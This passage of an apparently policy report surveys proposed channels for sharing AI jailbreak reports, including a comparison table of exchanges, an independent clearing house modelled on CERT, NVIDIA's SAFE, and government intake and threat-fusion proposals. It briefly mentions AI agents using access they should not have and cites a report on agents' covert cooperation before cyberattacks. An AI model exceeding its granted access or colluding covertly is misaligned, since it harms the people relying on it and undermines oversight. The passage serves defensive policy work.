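These obstacles justify carefully limiting who receives working jailbreaks, but they don't explain why the Forum publishes no totals. It could report how many jailbreaks members exchanged, how many models were affected and how long the fixes took. These figures wouldn't reveal a technique or a customer's data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for this kind of information.

### Proposed exchanges and clearing houses

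Researchers, companies and policy experts put forward several new channels in the summer of 2026. Most were still plans, as this table shows:

| Channel | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Confidential exchange between six developers | In use since 2025 |
| Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 | Open reporting of cybersecurity jailbreaks | In use since summer 2026 |
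| FLARE-AI | Sends outside researchers' reports to an established coordinator | Released in July 2026, at an early stage |
| SAFE | Confidential sharing of AI security incidents and near misses | Draft proposal, August 2026 |
| Independent clearing house | Receives, grades and distributes jailbreaks | Proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| US government intake process | Reproduces jailbreaks, assesses them and coordinates the response | Proposed by CNAS |
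| AI threat fusion centre | Combines government and company information about threats | Proposed by Hersman |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house would accept reports all year and grade them on a common scale. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and give the developers limited time to fix the problem. Afterward, researchers could publish and would receive a reward funded by the participating companies. The clearing house would also publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how quickly each company fixes them.

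Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this kind of work for software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI, a free tool from researchers at several US universities, already sends reports about AI systems to that centre. It could be the start of a clearing house, but a developer still has to respond when the centre contacts it, because the centre can't write a new classifier for the developer.

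The chip company NVIDIA and more than 120 other organisations announced SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, in August 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Members would report AI security incidents in confidence, investigate them together and publish tests and detection rules. The draft proposal covers both open and proprietary systems, so it would include developers that the Frontier Model Forum leaves out.

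NVIDIA intends SAFE mainly for failures of AI agents. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that when an agent uses access it should not have, there is often no signature to match or fix to install. He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because companies have little reason to publish them. Such reports could help developers of monitoring systems, but many would not involve jailbreaks.

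Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could agree on a severity scale or a minimum level of protection. All three companies already belong to the Forum, so the new body would extend sharing only if others joined.

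Other proposals give the government a larger role. CNAS wants two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to meet developers every month, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to its severity. This process could have given both sides of the Fable 5 dispute the same evidence before the government acted. Outsiders might still learn little from it. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models that August but chose not to publish it.

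Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls for a centre where government and AI companies would combine what they know about threats. She thinks the need is greatest in biology. Companies and officials already have ways to share information about cyberattacks, which are common, but no established channel for biological misuse, which is rare. Much of what the government knows about people trying to make biological weapons is also classified. Developers could use that information to decide what their filters should look for, but only if the government cleared some of their staff to see it or prepared a version safe to release.
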